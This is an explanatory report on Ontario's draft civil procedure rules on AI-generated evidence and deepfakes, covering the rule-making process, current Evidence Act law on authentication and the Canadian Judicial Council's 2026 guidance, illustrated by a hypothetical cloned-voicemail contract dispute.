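# Ontario's draft civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes

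## Ontario's proposal and the court terms needed to follow it

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, made up of judges, government lawyers and private lawyers, makes the rules for the province's civil courts. It has drafted rules on evidence made with artificial intelligence (AI), including deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos, made or altered with AI, that show something that did not happen. The committee has submitted the draft to Ontario's Attorney General, Doug Downey, who must approve the rules before they can take effect. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* on 3 November that the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text that month.

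If a party discloses that an AI system produced all or part of its evidence, a court may require the party to identify the system, its training data and the prompts (the instructions given to it), and to support the system's validity and reliability. If a court finds that a party offered material without disclosing that AI generated it, the court presumes that the material is inadmissible.

A valid system measures what its user says it measures, and a reliable one gives consistent results under similar conditions. Acknowledged AI evidence is material that a party discloses as AI-made. An accident investigator's reconstruction software might produce it. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) credits the term to Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo. Unacknowledged AI evidence is AI-made material that a party offers without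 saying so, including deepfakes.

These descriptions rest on a summary that Lauwers gave the newspaper Law Times in October 2026, so the exact wording of the rules may be narrower or wider. He was summarising the 2026 draft, which followed a 2025 consultation with the profession and which he calls "seriously amended". He explains the reasoning behind it as "judicial control, rather than prohibition, is the practical response to AI". The draft therefore gives judges power to ask questions and exclude material, but does not ban any tool. Understanding those powers requires some terms from the law of evidence.

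### A voicemail in a contract dispute

Suppose a roofing company sues a landlord for $300,000. The written contract covers one building. The company says the landlord ordered work on a second building by voicemail, and it wants the court to hear the recording. The landlord says she never made the call.

The company is the proponent of the voicemail, the party that offers it as evidence. It must first show that the recording is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it at all. If the recording is admitted, the court then decides its weight, or how much it counts. A judge could admit the voicemail but give it almost no weight because the line is poor and the speaker never says which building she means.

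Much of the argument over deepfakes is about which of these two stages should deal with doubts. In *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026), Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, says that a court presented with a photograph currently asks whether it is technically a photograph, admits it if so, and then decides how much weight to give it. The 2026 draft would have courts consider AI fabrication earlier, when they decide admissibility.

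Authenticity is whether a piece of evidence is what its proponent says it is. Here the company says the file is a message that the landlord left on a certain day. An authentic message can still be untrue (she might have been bluffing about the second building), so authenticity concerns only where the recording came from, which can itself be hard to show. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued guidance on digital media evidence in October 2026. As the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidance recognizes that storage logs can help show that nobody changed a file after the system saved it, but cannot show that the content was real when it arrived. If someone played a synthetic voice down the phone line, the company's voicemail system would have stored it just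 as it stores a real message.

The party with the burden of proof on a point loses that point if the evidence leaves the court undecided. The usual standard in a civil case is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, which is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The roofing company carries the burden on its claim as a whole, so it must persuade the court that the landlord probably ordered the extra work. The burden on narrower points can shift during a case. Lauwers described the draft's procedure for challenging suspected AI material as "a bit of a flip on onus" (another word for burden). According to *E-discovery is changing what lawyers ask and when they ask it* (Wilbur, 2026), the 2026 draft would require the company to provide evidence that the voicemail is authentic if the landlord showed that it could reasonably be AI-generated.

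Judges can also exclude relevant evidence after weighing its probative value, how far it helps to prove a disputed fact, against its prejudicial effect, the harm it may do to a fair decision. Evidence is prejudicial in this sense if it may have more influence than it deserves, or the wrong kind of influence. Damaging the other side's case is not enough, since all good evidence does that. If the voicemail included a racist remark that had nothing to do with roofing, the remark could turn the court against the landlord without making it any more likely that she ordered the work. Deepfakes raise a similar concern even after they are exposed. Lauwers told a webinar in June 2026, citing academic research, that people who learn a recording is fake still let it influence their decisions.

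A lay witness tells the court what he or she saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give opinions, based on special training or experience. The landlord's former assistant could testify as a lay witness that he recognizes her voice in the recording, and an audio examiner could testify as an expert about signs of editing in the file. Voice cloning weakens the assistant's evidence even if he is honest, because a good clone sounds like the landlord to people who know her. Justice Nordheimer of the Ontario Court of Appeal had already suggested in *R v Aslami*, a case quoted in the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, that certain digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate it. According to Lee, the Judicial Council also cautions in its guidance that a witness who says only "I received this video from another person" has shown possession of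 a file but has not vouched for its contents.

In Ontario, the finder of fact, who then decides what happened, may be a judge or a jury. Oatley Vigmond's *Jury Practice* explains that section 108 of the Courts of Justice Act lets a party in the Superior Court of Justice ask for a jury to decide disputed facts, damages or both, with exceptions. Small Claims Court has no juries. According to *Significant Changes to Rule 76 Simplified Procedure Actions Are Here* (Cowan, 2019), claims of up to $200,000 under the Superior Court's simplified procedure lost the jury option from January 2020, apart from a few kinds of case such as libel and false imprisonment. The roofing claim is for more than $200,000.

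In a jury trial, the judge can rule on the voicemail while the jurors are out of the room, and they never hear it if the judge excludes it. But a judge sitting alone must listen to the recording to decide whether it is admissible and, if she excludes it, decide the case as though she had not heard it. Lauwers raised this problem at the webinar, saying there is an argument that neither the trial judge nor the finder of fact should decide whether something is a deepfake.

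### Which courts the rules would govern

The Rules of Civil Procedure set out the steps of a civil lawsuit in Ontario, from starting a claim and exchanging documents through to trial and appeal. They are a regulation, which is law that a body makes under powers given by a statute, in this case the Courts of Justice Act. Section 66 of the Act allows the Civil Rules Committee to make rules about practice and procedure in the Superior Court of Justice and the Court of Appeal, subject to the Attorney General's approval, according to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Civil Rules Committee* page. The committee often passes regulations that amend the rules. One that the province filed in August 2026 requires parties and expert witnesses to certify the accuracy of quotations in their written arguments and reports, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure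 (O. Reg. 275/26)*.

Ontario's existing *Rules of Civil Procedure* (1990) include Rule 53, on evidence at trial, and Rule 4.1, on the duty of experts. Most of the law of evidence comes from past judgments and the federal and provincial Evidence Acts.

An amendment to the Rules of Civil Procedure would not change the rules for Small Claims Court, family or criminal cases. The committee also makes the Small Claims Court rules, but as a separate set. Part IV of the Government of Ontario's *Courts of Justice Act* (1990) gives family and criminal cases their own committees and rules.

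That boundary matters because much of the reported trouble falls outside it, in family and criminal cases. Justice Jill Presser of the Superior Court said at the June webinar that fabricated evidence is becoming a serious problem in family cases, and gave the example of AI-generated chains of text messages full of threats. In criminal law, the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* (2026) reports "numerous" cases on the assessment and admissibility of deepfakes. In civil law, Mach found no reported Canadian ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence as of late October 2026, so Ontario is writing its civil rules largely ahead of civil case law. The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in civil cases, because a fake that goes undetected produces no ruling. Emily Hazlett, a class-action defence lawyer whom Mach interviewed, pointed out that a successful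 deepfake is one that nobody detects.

### How AI produces a recording of something nobody said

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound after training on large numbers of existing examples. The methods differ by medium.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow others. To write, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can write an invoice or an exchange of angry text messages that no one ever sent.

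Many image generators work by removing visual noise, or random speckle. During training, engineers add more and more noise to real pictures, and the system learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and a written description, then removes the noise in stages until an image that fits the description remains. Video generators can extend this method across many frames, so that a face or a room stays consistent as it moves.

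Voice cloning systems train on recordings of many speakers and learn how people's speech differs. Given a short sample of a particular voice, such a system can identify its characteristic features and use them to speak any typed sentence. If the landlord in the roofing case had once given a radio interview, that recording might be enough. A forger could also alter a genuine message from her, keeping the greeting and replacing the building's address.

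A genuine voicemail records sound that a microphone picked up at a particular moment, but a cloned one can sound identical when no such event took place. Hazlett acknowledged that forgery is old, but in her view generative AI has made it easier and faster, and potentially more sophisticated.

### Fakes that pass and originals that fail

One danger is that a court accepts a fake as real. The clearest known attempt comes from California, where a trial court dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* in 2025 after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted material, including video testimony, that AI appeared to have created or altered. The speakers' flat delivery and stiff faces were among the signs of AI use in the videos. Hazlett worries about what will happen when the technology no longer leaves such signs.

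Software cannot yet reliably replace a judge's own assessment of whether evidence is AI-generated. Grossman co-directs a Canadian team that is building a free detection tool for courts, in which several algorithms vote on whether AI generated an item. She told The Canadian Press, in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026), that she had tried it twice in real-life situations, and both times the algorithms' results differed too much to be useful.

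The opposite danger is that a court dismisses real evidence as fake. As more people learn about deepfakes, it becomes easier for someone caught on a genuine recording to claim that AI generated it. Commentators call this advantage the "liar's dividend", and lawyers call its use in court the "deepfake defence". The landlord, for example, could remember leaving the voicemail and still tell the court that anyone could have cloned her voice. Hazlett said that the Canadian cases so far have typically been of this kind, and mostly criminal. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision that Lee discusses, the defence alleged that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The judge agreed that deepfakes are real and getting better, but dismissed the allegation because nothing supported it.

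Such a claim can be hard to refute even when it is false. Grossman said that social media platforms compress images and tend to strip out their metadata, the embedded details of when and how a device made a file. Grossman also said that emailing a file back and forth changes its data. By the time a case reaches court, perhaps three years later, the original is often gone. Suppose the roofing company's manager had forwarded the voicemail to two colleagues and then replaced his phone. The surviving copy would lack the metadata that could prove it wasn't a fake.

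A rule that makes it harder to use fake recordings can make it easier to dismiss real ones, and vice versa. If a bare allegation were enough to make the company prove its recording authentic, courts would catch more clones, but any party facing a damaging recording could force its opponent to pay for an audio expert. If the landlord had to prove that the voicemail was synthetic, the liar's dividend would shrink, but a victim of a good clone with no access to the forger's computer would probably lose. In Lee's account, the Judicial Council's non-binding guidance takes a middle position by saying that a challenger should bring some evidence beyond the possibility of fakery, such as unexplained edits, a missing original, gaps in the file's history or a reason for someone to fabricate it. Even that list can be awkward to apply to the forwarded voicemail, since an honest company may well have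 lost the original.

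## How the draft rules were written and what must happen before they bind

A change to the Rules of Civil Procedure would bind judges and parties, unlike the Judicial Council's guidance. Before it can do so, the Civil Rules Committee must vote for it twice and the Attorney General must approve it.

### From proposal to regulation

Anyone can write to the committee's secretary to suggest a rule change. The chair and the secretary decide whether to put the suggestion on the agenda, and if they leave it off, the chair tells the other members why. The chair and the secretary can send a complicated subject to a subcommittee, which may include outsiders with useful expertise and often consults lawyers' groups. The AI subcommittee is a standing one, so it continues its work after it reports.

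In the later steps, as the Court of Appeal for Ontario describes them, the committee debates a proposal in principle, often amends it, and votes. If the members approve it, a legislative drafter turns it into the text of a rule. The members debate that text, sometimes change it, and vote a second time. If they approve the text, it goes to the Attorney General. After he approves it, it is filed as a regulation, published on e-Laws (the province's online collection of statutes and regulations) and announced in a notice on Ontario's Regulatory Registry.

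The steps after the second vote can take only weeks. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 2/26* (2026), an amendment that deals partly with where a lawsuit starts, was made on 9 December 2025, approved on 17 December and filed on 6 January 2026. For the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), the amendment on the accuracy of quotations, approval took five weeks, from 6 July to 10 August, and filing took another two days. The committee typically meets four times a year, so the two votes may well take longer than the steps that follow.

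The committee has 29 members. Sixteen are judges or other judicial officers, from the chief justices to the administrative judge of Small Claims Court. Nine are lawyers in private practice, and four represent the Attorney General or the administration of the courts. Litigants have no seats. Judges hold a majority but do not make the final decision. Until about 1941, judges made the rules alone. That changed after F.H. Barlow, who surveyed Ontario's justice system at the Attorney General's request, suggested in 1939 that practising lawyers often see a problem from the litigant's side more clearly than judges do.

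The committee deliberates in confidence, and the papers it commissions or produces are also confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how members voted on the AI rules or which arguments persuaded them to amend the draft. They depend on what the subcommittee releases for comment and what participants choose to disclose, which is why much of the draft's history comes from Justice Lauwers and the organisations that responded to him.

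### Two years of drafting

Lauwers set up the AI subcommittee because he expected AI to reach trial courts soon. He explained his reasons in an interview that October, the Ontario Bar Association's *Justice of Ontario's Top Court Urges Lawyers and Judges to Prepare* (2024). Lawyers in the United States and British Columbia had cited cases that AI had invented, and parties might also offer unreliable AI-assisted evidence or use a deepfake to mislead a court. By then the committee had responded to the invented cases with rules on checking citations, and it was considering whether parties should have to name the AI program behind evidence such as an accident reconstruction. Lauwers said experts agreed that deepfakes would be easy to produce and very hard to detect, but he said it was unclear whether they would become a major problem for the courts.

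In mid-July 2025 the subcommittee asked the profession to comment on four proposals: a definition of AI, a duty of disclosure, a procedure for challenging authenticity and a test for expert evidence. Their exact wording is public because the Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025), a submission dated 15 September, quotes each one. The commission, the province's main law reform agency, called all four "strong in concept and purpose" and commented mainly on details. It also wanted a rule requiring courts to consider access to justice when applying the others, because it feared that poorer litigants and those without lawyers could not afford to contest an opponent's AI evidence.

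The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued in a letter to Lauwers on 11 September that courts could already apply existing law to AI evidence, according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*. Its president, Anna Wong, said the association took no position on new rules but wanted to hear more of the subcommittee's thinking. A third submission, the Ontario Bar Association's *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 17 September.

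The subcommittee then held a town hall on 27 October 2025. According to a Law Commission lawyer's later paraphrase, Lauwers said there that bias in AI was too complex to write into a rule until researchers better understood how to measure it. That lawyer, Lindsay (2025), objected in *AI and Bias* that the original consultation paper had not mentioned bias. She wrote on 1 December, the day before a separate consultation session on the subject, partly in response to documents the subcommittee had circulated that same day. Her submission refers to three numbered rules, on disclosure, deepfakes and expert evidence, so the subcommittee had reorganised its four proposals by then. It also seems to have changed its mind about bias later, since Lauwers treated two forms of it as priorities in his October 2026 summary.

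The draft became better known among lawyers during 2026. The materials for the Law Society of Ontario's *Technology and Legal Practice 2026* (2026), a conference on 28 April, included Lauwers's slides on admitting AI-generated evidence. Law Times reported that he said at the 18 June webinar that the profession would soon receive a consultation package on the evidence rules, and that some people might already have seen an earlier version.

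It is unclear whether that package went out for formal consultation. Some text did circulate, since LexisNexis Canada's *Balancing innovation integrity and access to justice*, the host's account of the webinar, links to a document titled "Proposed Draft Amendments to Rule 53 for Approval in Principle". But Wilbur's November account of the draft's history mentions only the consultation that began in 2025. Part of the package also moved too fast for a second full round of comment. Lauwers told the webinar that the package would include a rule on certifying quotations, and that regulation is dated 6 July, only 18 days later. These facts fit informal circulation better than a new consultation, but they do not rule out a consultation.

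The committee has used its website to consult the public on other subjects. On 23 April 2026, the Court of Appeal for Ontario page had another subcommittee's consultation paper on whether court orders should stay on hold during an appeal, and invited comments until 27 June. The AI subcommittee's entry on the same page had no draft or paper attached.

### The position in early December 2026

As of 5 December, there were no reports that the revised text had been published, so the public knew the version submitted to Attorney General Downey only through Lauwers's summary. The webinar document predates that submission and may differ from it. An approved rule would appear on e-Laws and the Regulatory Registry. Parties do not have to comply with the rules until they are in force.

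It is also hard to tell which stage the draft has reached. The title of the webinar document places it before the vote in principle. But Lauwers said the rules have gone to the Attorney General, which is supposed to happen after the second vote. That suggests both votes are over and only approval and filing remain. However, he was also still waiting for revised text, which a legislative drafter produces between the votes. If he meant that text, the committee would have to debate and approve it before Downey could. A second vote is probably still to come, unless the Attorney General's office asked for changes to wording the committee had already adopted.

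### Whether the committee can change the law of evidence

The rules could still be challenged in court even if the Attorney General approved them. Section 66 of the Courts of Justice Act lets the committee make rules on practice and procedure, whereas substantive law covers people's rights and obligations, such as whether the landlord must pay for work she ordered by voicemail. Rules of evidence are hard to classify as one or the other because they govern what happens in the courtroom, but a company that cannot use its only recording may lose money it is owed.

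In *Circosta v. Lilly* (1967), the Court of Appeal considered a rule that determined whether the court would receive certain evidence. Justice Kelly accepted that the rule was procedural "in a broad sense" but found that it also changed the substantive law. He saw very little difference between it and a rule that would let parties prove certain facts by hearsay (second-hand statements, which courts usually exclude). He held that only the Legislature could take away a substantive right of this kind, so the rule was beyond the powers of the rules committee of the day.

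A presumption that undisclosed AI material is inadmissible closely resembles the rule that failed in *Circosta* in 1967. In response, the committee would rely on section 66(2), which dates from 1984 and allows it to make rules on listed subjects "even though they alter or conform to the substantive law". Lauwers, in an essay on the committee's role, writes that the Legislature plainly meant this provision to overrule *Circosta*. The draft must still fall within one of the listed subjects.

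The list covers most stages of a lawsuit. One item covers discovery and other disclosure before a hearing, including the admissibility and use of the resulting evidence. Another covers the court's appointment of independent experts, including the admissibility of their reports. Broader items, including the conduct of proceedings and the conduct of trials, do not mention admissibility.

A duty to disclose AI use before a hearing fits the item on disclosure, and so does excluding evidence as a penalty for breaking that duty. If the roofing company had made the voicemail with a voice generator and not disclosed that, a court that excluded the recording would be enforcing a disclosure rule, much as courts refuse evidence that a party serves too late. The draft's other route to exclusion is harder to fit under that item. If the landlord shows that the voicemail could reasonably be AI-generated,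 the company must produce evidence of authenticity even if it has never used AI and has nothing to disclose. That procedure probably has to rest on the broader items.

The company could then argue that the Legislature mentioned admissibility where it meant to include it, and left it out of the items on proceedings and trials. The stronger argument seems to be that the Legislature wrote section 66(2) to undo a decision about admissibility, so a narrow reading would defeat its purpose. Even so, the committee's rule would be easier to defend if the final text tied exclusion closely to a failure to disclose.

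Lauwers describes the power modestly, saying the committee may supplement the law or make "interstitial" (gap-filling) changes in the listed areas. The draft can be defended on those terms because, as Wong pointed out, Ontario law already requires a party to show that its evidence is authentic. The new procedure would mainly settle when a doubt about AI is serious enough to require an answer, and who must give it. But Lauwers chairs the committee whose power he is describing, and he gives his view in an essay on a court's website, not in a judgment.

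Under the Act, the committee's rules may also supplement a statute on matters of practice and procedure, but they may not conflict with one. The subcommittee said in 2025 that its proposals dealt with issues that the Ontario and Canada Evidence Acts do not explicitly address. The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied that the Ontario Act "already contemplates safeguards for electronic records". If a judge found that a new rule excluded a recording that the statute would admit, the statute would prevail. The Legislature could remove both doubts by amending the Evidence Act, but that would be slower, and Lauwers sees speed as one reason for giving the committee its power.

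### The Civil Rules Review

While the AI subcommittee worked on a few rules of evidence, another group was rewriting the Rules of Civil Procedure as a whole. Downey and Chief Justice Geoffrey Morawetz of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice announced this project in autumn 2023 and launched it in January 2024, according to the court's *Civil Rules Review*. Justice Cary Boswell and the litigator Allison Speigel lead it. Their working group published sweeping proposals in April 2025 and originally hoped the reforms would take effect in January 2026, according to Lenczner Slaght's *Updated Proposals for Changes to Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure Are Coming* (2025). After extensive criticism from lawyers, the group released its final policy report on 15 December 2025.

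The report's plan for discovery, the stage at which parties exchange documents and question each other before trial, would affect disputes over AI evidence. Ontario parties must currently produce relevant documents, including those that hurt their own case. The working group would have each side begin with the documents it relies on and witness statements. Kathryn Manning, a litigator on the AI subcommittee, told Wilbur that this would probably move the work of electronic discovery earlier in the case rather than lighten it. Questions about where a recording came from would presumably come up earlier too.

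Published accounts differ on what else a party would have to produce. Wilbur reports that parties would also produce documents they know the other side would need. Lenczner Slaght's *The Future of Civil Litigation in Ontario* (2025), a law firm's analysis from the week after the report came out, states that the working group no longer proposes production of "known adverse documents". The firm's account is probably more reliable, since it records that the group proposed this duty earlier and then dropped it.

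This difference could decide a deepfake case. Suppose the roofing company's manager had emailed a colleague about cloning the landlord's voice. The company would have to produce the voicemail under either account, because it relies on the recording, and on Wilbur's account it would also have to produce the email. On the law firm's account, the landlord could request further documents, but she would need some reason to suspect that the email existed. If parties have to volunteer less, a victim of forgery depends more on the AI rules and on a court's willingness to order more disclosure.

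None of this is certain to happen. The review's last phase goes through the Civil Rules Committee, so its proposals must follow the same procedure as the AI draft. Wilbur still called them proposals in November 2026. At the end of that month, Semple (2026) asked in *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario* whether it was too soon to say that a review which "started with a bang" would end with a whimper.

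The Toronto Lawyers' Association had complained in September 2025 that the subcommittee's July report did not explain how the AI rules would work alongside this overhaul. Morawetz, who helped to launch the review, sits on the Civil Rules Committee, and according to the committee's web page the two groups work "hand in glove", but that coordination doesn't show lawyers how the two sets of rules would fit together. The document from the June webinar would amend Rule 53, which deals with evidence at trial. Under the review's final report, most claims for between $50,000 and $500,000 would go to a summary hearing instead of a trial. The company's $300,000 claim in the roofing case would normally be one of them, so rules on deepfakes that applied only at trial would not cover the voicemail.

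## How Ontario courts handle doubtful digital evidence today

Until new rules take effect, an Ontario judge ruling on the roofing company's voicemail will apply law that predates voice cloning. The judge must decide whether the company has done enough to show that the landlord left the message, whether the file is an acceptable copy, and whether hearing it would do more harm than good.

### Authentication at common law

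Under the judge-made common law, the oldest part of this law, a party that offers a photograph or video must show that it depicts the event in question and that nobody has altered it in a way that matters. According to Jen, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Law Stack Exchange, it is usually enough for the person who took the picture to testify that they did not alter it. Circumstantial evidence also counts. For a voicemail, someone who knows the speaker's voice might testify. For a text message, the recipient might testify, or the message might contain details that only the supposed sender knew.

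Courts can admit a recording that has been edited. In *Dainov v. Lee*, a case about a minor car crash, the plaintiff objected to edited dashboard camera video. The Superior Court required that the video represent the events fairly and accurately and not impair the fairness of the trial. According to CANTECH Law's *Dashboard Camera Evidence* (2019), the court found the video reliable enough and, because it was the only important evidence of the accident, dismissed the claim without a full trial. The voicemail could decide the roofing case in the same way.

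### The Ontario and Canada Evidence Acts

Since 2000, both Evidence Acts have included provisions on electronic material. The Ontario Act covers matters within the province's jurisdiction, including contract claims like the roofing company's. The federal Act covers criminal cases and other federal matters.

Under section 34.1 of Ontario's *Evidence Act* (1990), the party offering an electronic record must prove its authenticity by "evidence capable of supporting a finding" that the record is what the party claims. The federal *Canada Evidence Act* (1985) uses nearly the same words. In *R. v. Hirsch* (2017), the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal suggested that the federal provisions codify the common-law rule. *Social Media Evidence in Canada Part 2* (2021) accepts this but describes the provisions as much broader than the common-law rule.

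This is a low threshold. At this stage, the judge does not have to believe that the landlord probably left the message. If her former assistant testifies that he recognizes her voice, a court could reasonably find from his evidence that she left it, so the company has met the test even if the judge doubts him. Three lawyers at the firm Torys, writing for the International Bar Association, call admissibility "not an onerous standard".

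The company must also satisfy the best evidence rule, which traditionally required the original of a document instead of a copy. That requirement makes little sense for digital files, since a copy can be identical to the original. The Acts therefore let a party rely on the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the file. Ontario also accepts evidence of reliable encryption.

Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the Ontario Act treats the system's integrity as proved in any of these situations:

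- Evidence supports a finding that the computer was working properly at all relevant times, or that any fault did not affect the record, and there are no other reasonable grounds to doubt the system.
- The opposing party recorded or stored the file.
- An outsider recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, and not under the control of the party offering it.

The roofing company kept the voicemail on its own system, so it would need the first of these. An affidavit (a sworn written statement) from its office manager, given to the best of her knowledge and belief, could be enough, and the landlord would have a right to cross-examine her. If a telephone carrier had stored the message instead, the company could rely on the carrier's ordinary business practice, and the landlord would need the court's permission to question the carrier.

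Courts may not apply even this requirement strictly. A commentator on Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, who has long worked with experts in records-management technology, argues that courts completely ignore the need to prove system integrity under both Acts. This is one practitioner's complaint, not a survey of rulings. If it is right, the presumption weakens the safeguard less than it seems to, because judges were not enforcing the safeguard anyway.

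The electronic-records provisions change only the rules on authentication and best evidence. A record can satisfy both and still be hearsay, as Slaw's *Authentication vs Hearsay* (2014) points out in discussing a prosecution that relied on a seller's records. If the landlord made the statement in the voicemail, hearsay law would probably not keep it out, because courts generally allow a party to use an opponent's own statements against her.

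### How a good fake could get in

The federal Act and many of its provincial counterparts presume the integrity of the system that stored electronic evidence if it was working properly, for the purposes of the best evidence rule. Mach describes the presumption more broadly, reporting that the evidence itself is presumed authentic and accurate if a properly working system stored it. Friedman, the electronic-evidence litigator, argues that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard, but the company must still authenticate the voicemail separately.

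In practice, though, Friedman's worry seems justified. Suppose the company's manager cloned the landlord's voice and played the result over the phone. The office manager can honestly swear that the voicemail system worked perfectly, and the former assistant that the voice sounds like the landlord's. The company has then met both requirements without anyone having to explain how the sound was produced.

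The landlord could call an expert to say the voice is synthetic. But that opinion would not show that the voicemail system had malfunctioned, so it might not rebut the presumption. It would concern authenticity, on which the expert and the assistant would disagree. A judge could well decide that the assistant's evidence could still support a finding for the company, admit the recording, and leave the disagreement for the end of the trial. The low threshold can therefore let in a fake that the other side has seriously challenged, as well as one that nobody has noticed.

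The harm this does depends partly on whether a judge or a jury decides the case. A judge sitting alone hears the recording anyway and can choose to give it no weight. The Torys lawyers are more concerned that a convincing deepfake may sway a jury.

Judges can also exclude evidence whose prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value. This safeguard works best against evidence that adds little, such as the racist remark in the earlier version of the voicemail. A recording of the landlord ordering the disputed work would, if genuine, be the most useful evidence in the case, so a forger would have strong reason to fake one. Unless the judge already has good grounds to doubt the recording, this test will tend to favour admitting it.

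### What judges have done with claims of fakery

The two recent Ontario decisions that the Canadian Judicial Council cites are criminal cases from the Ontario Court of Justice. In *R. v. Medow*, 2025 ONCJ 661, a man faced charges that included impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer and assaulting an officer causing bodily harm. The charges arose from an encounter with an officer who had stopped a motorist. The officer's body camera and car camera both recorded the whole encounter. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the accused suggested that the footage was digitally altered or a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

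Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice of the spread of realistic deepfake technology, accepting it as fact without proof, but declined to infer that anyone had altered the video to incriminate the accused. A forger would presumably have had to make matching changes to recordings from two cameras, which makes the allegation less plausible than a similar claim about a single audio file. Jones also warned courts not to let the authentication *voir dire*, the hearing on whether to admit digital evidence, become "meaningless" as fakes improve.

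*R. v. Cheng*, 2025 ONCJ 252, treated the same kind of doubt as a question of weight. According to Lee, the court agreed that it had to consider carefully how much weight to give the exhibits because people can manipulate electronic records. So a general concern about manipulation may affect how much a judge relies on a record without keeping it out of evidence.

The Court of Appeal for Ontario had expressed stronger concern in *R. v. Aslami* in 2021. Justice Nordheimer wrote that there are "too many ways" for a determined person to disguise what electronic evidence really is. His warning is in tension with the presumption of integrity, because a person can fake evidence on a computer that works properly.

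No reported Ontario civil ruling from 2025 or 2026 fills the gap. The Torys lawyers do cite a 2026 British Columbia Supreme Court decision, *Head v. John Doe*, alongside their account of how Jones rejected the alteration claim in *Medow*.

In *Breton v. Ministry of Health and Social Services* (2025), Quebec's access-to-information commission considered documents that were openly AI-generated. The commission recognized that such material can mislead, but admitted some of it because source documents sufficiently corroborated it, it had probative value, and administrative tribunals apply flexible rules of evidence. An Ontario civil court has less flexibility, though it could also compare AI output with its source documents.

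Older forgeries give some idea of how existing law handles a fake once it is discovered. In *Lenihan v. Shanker*, a high-conflict family case decided in 2021, the Superior Court did not need a special AI rule to identify forgery. The case involved forged emails supposedly from a former spouse and forged affidavits from witnesses, and Suzie Dunn lists it in a presentation under low-tech fake content. CANTECH Law quotes a family-law judgment, probably the same one, in which the court observed that "any electronic medium can be spoofed", including messages on software designed for secure communication between separated parents.

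### The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance

The Canadian Judicial Council released two documents on 20 October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). One is the second edition of guidelines, first published in 2024, on courts' own use of AI. Under these guidelines, courts must be open about which AI tools they use and how, although individual judges will not typically have to disclose their use. The other document covers digital media evidence and provides checklists for judges to use when they suspect, or a party alleges, that AI created or altered an exhibit.

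The evidence guidance is not binding and does not create new law. The Council says it is meant to explain how existing principles apply now that convincing fakes are cheap to make. According to Lee, judges following the guidance should consider authentication and weight separately from reliability, which is whether the court can reasonably rely on the material for its purpose.

The questions that follow depend on how AI entered the case. If a party discloses that it used AI, the judge should ask about reliability, much as with expert evidence:

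- whether the field accepts the tool
- whether someone can explain and test its method
- whether its error rates are known
- whether a human oversaw its use
- whether the witness can explain how AI shaped the result

When a party presents AI-made material as an authentic record, authenticity is the main concern. The Council cautions judges against relying on their own eyes and advises them to treat a commercial detector's result only as an aid. It notes that courts can already respond to deliberate fabrication with sanctions, contempt proceedings or a finding of abuse of process, and that perjury and obstruction charges are also possible.

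The guidance also covers indirect AI evidence, where AI helped to write a document but its output is not the exhibit. Suppose the roofing company's manager used a chatbot to draft his affidavit about the landlord's call. The affidavit is still his evidence, and the judge should ask whether he reviewed it, can explain the basis for each statement, and can separate what he remembers from what the software wrote.

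The Council also gives judges questions to ask about enhanced recordings. If the company had used AI to clean up the voicemail, which was left over a poor phone line, the judge would ask for the original and whether the software had only made the speech clearer or had filled in missing sound. Filling in sound could change the character of the voice or a word, such as one in the building's address. The Council warns that technology can look more precise than it is, and suggests that a judge might instruct the jury about those limits or allow the enhanced version for demonstration only.

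The most important advice for the voicemail is that judges should not treat routine use of a system as proof of authenticity. Someone can alter footage even if the camera worked perfectly. A judge who followed this advice would not accept the office manager's affidavit as proof of where the voice came from, and would ask who could vouch for the message itself. Without such a witness, the voicemail could still be admissible, but the Council says the lack of one can reduce the weight of the evidence and justify a closer look.

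The guidance also encourages parties who can reasonably expect a dispute over authenticity to disclose early and keep files in their original format. That advice would have helped the manager had he seen it before replacing his phone. Manning, the litigator on the AI subcommittee, welcomed the guidance because lawyers want judges to have the tools to deal with a fast-changing area. The guidance does not raise the threshold for admission, which only a change in the law can do.

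### Whether current law is enough

A year before this guidance appeared, the Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that courts could interpret existing law to cover AI evidence. Its president, Anna Wong, told Law Times that the "most fundamental question" was whether the changes were necessary now, since people could mislead courts with doctored photos and videos before AI. The association accepted that ensuring the electronic-records provisions cover AI was "a valid consideration", but asked why the subcommittee needed a different test for false content.

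The association is right that existing law covers AI-generated evidence. The Ontario Act defines an electronic record as data that a computer system or similar device records or stores, and defines data as representations of information or concepts "in any form". That definition includes cloned voicemails as well as real ones. The party offering an electronic record must already prove its authenticity, so the subcommittee could not justify a new rule by saying that AI evidence falls outside the law.

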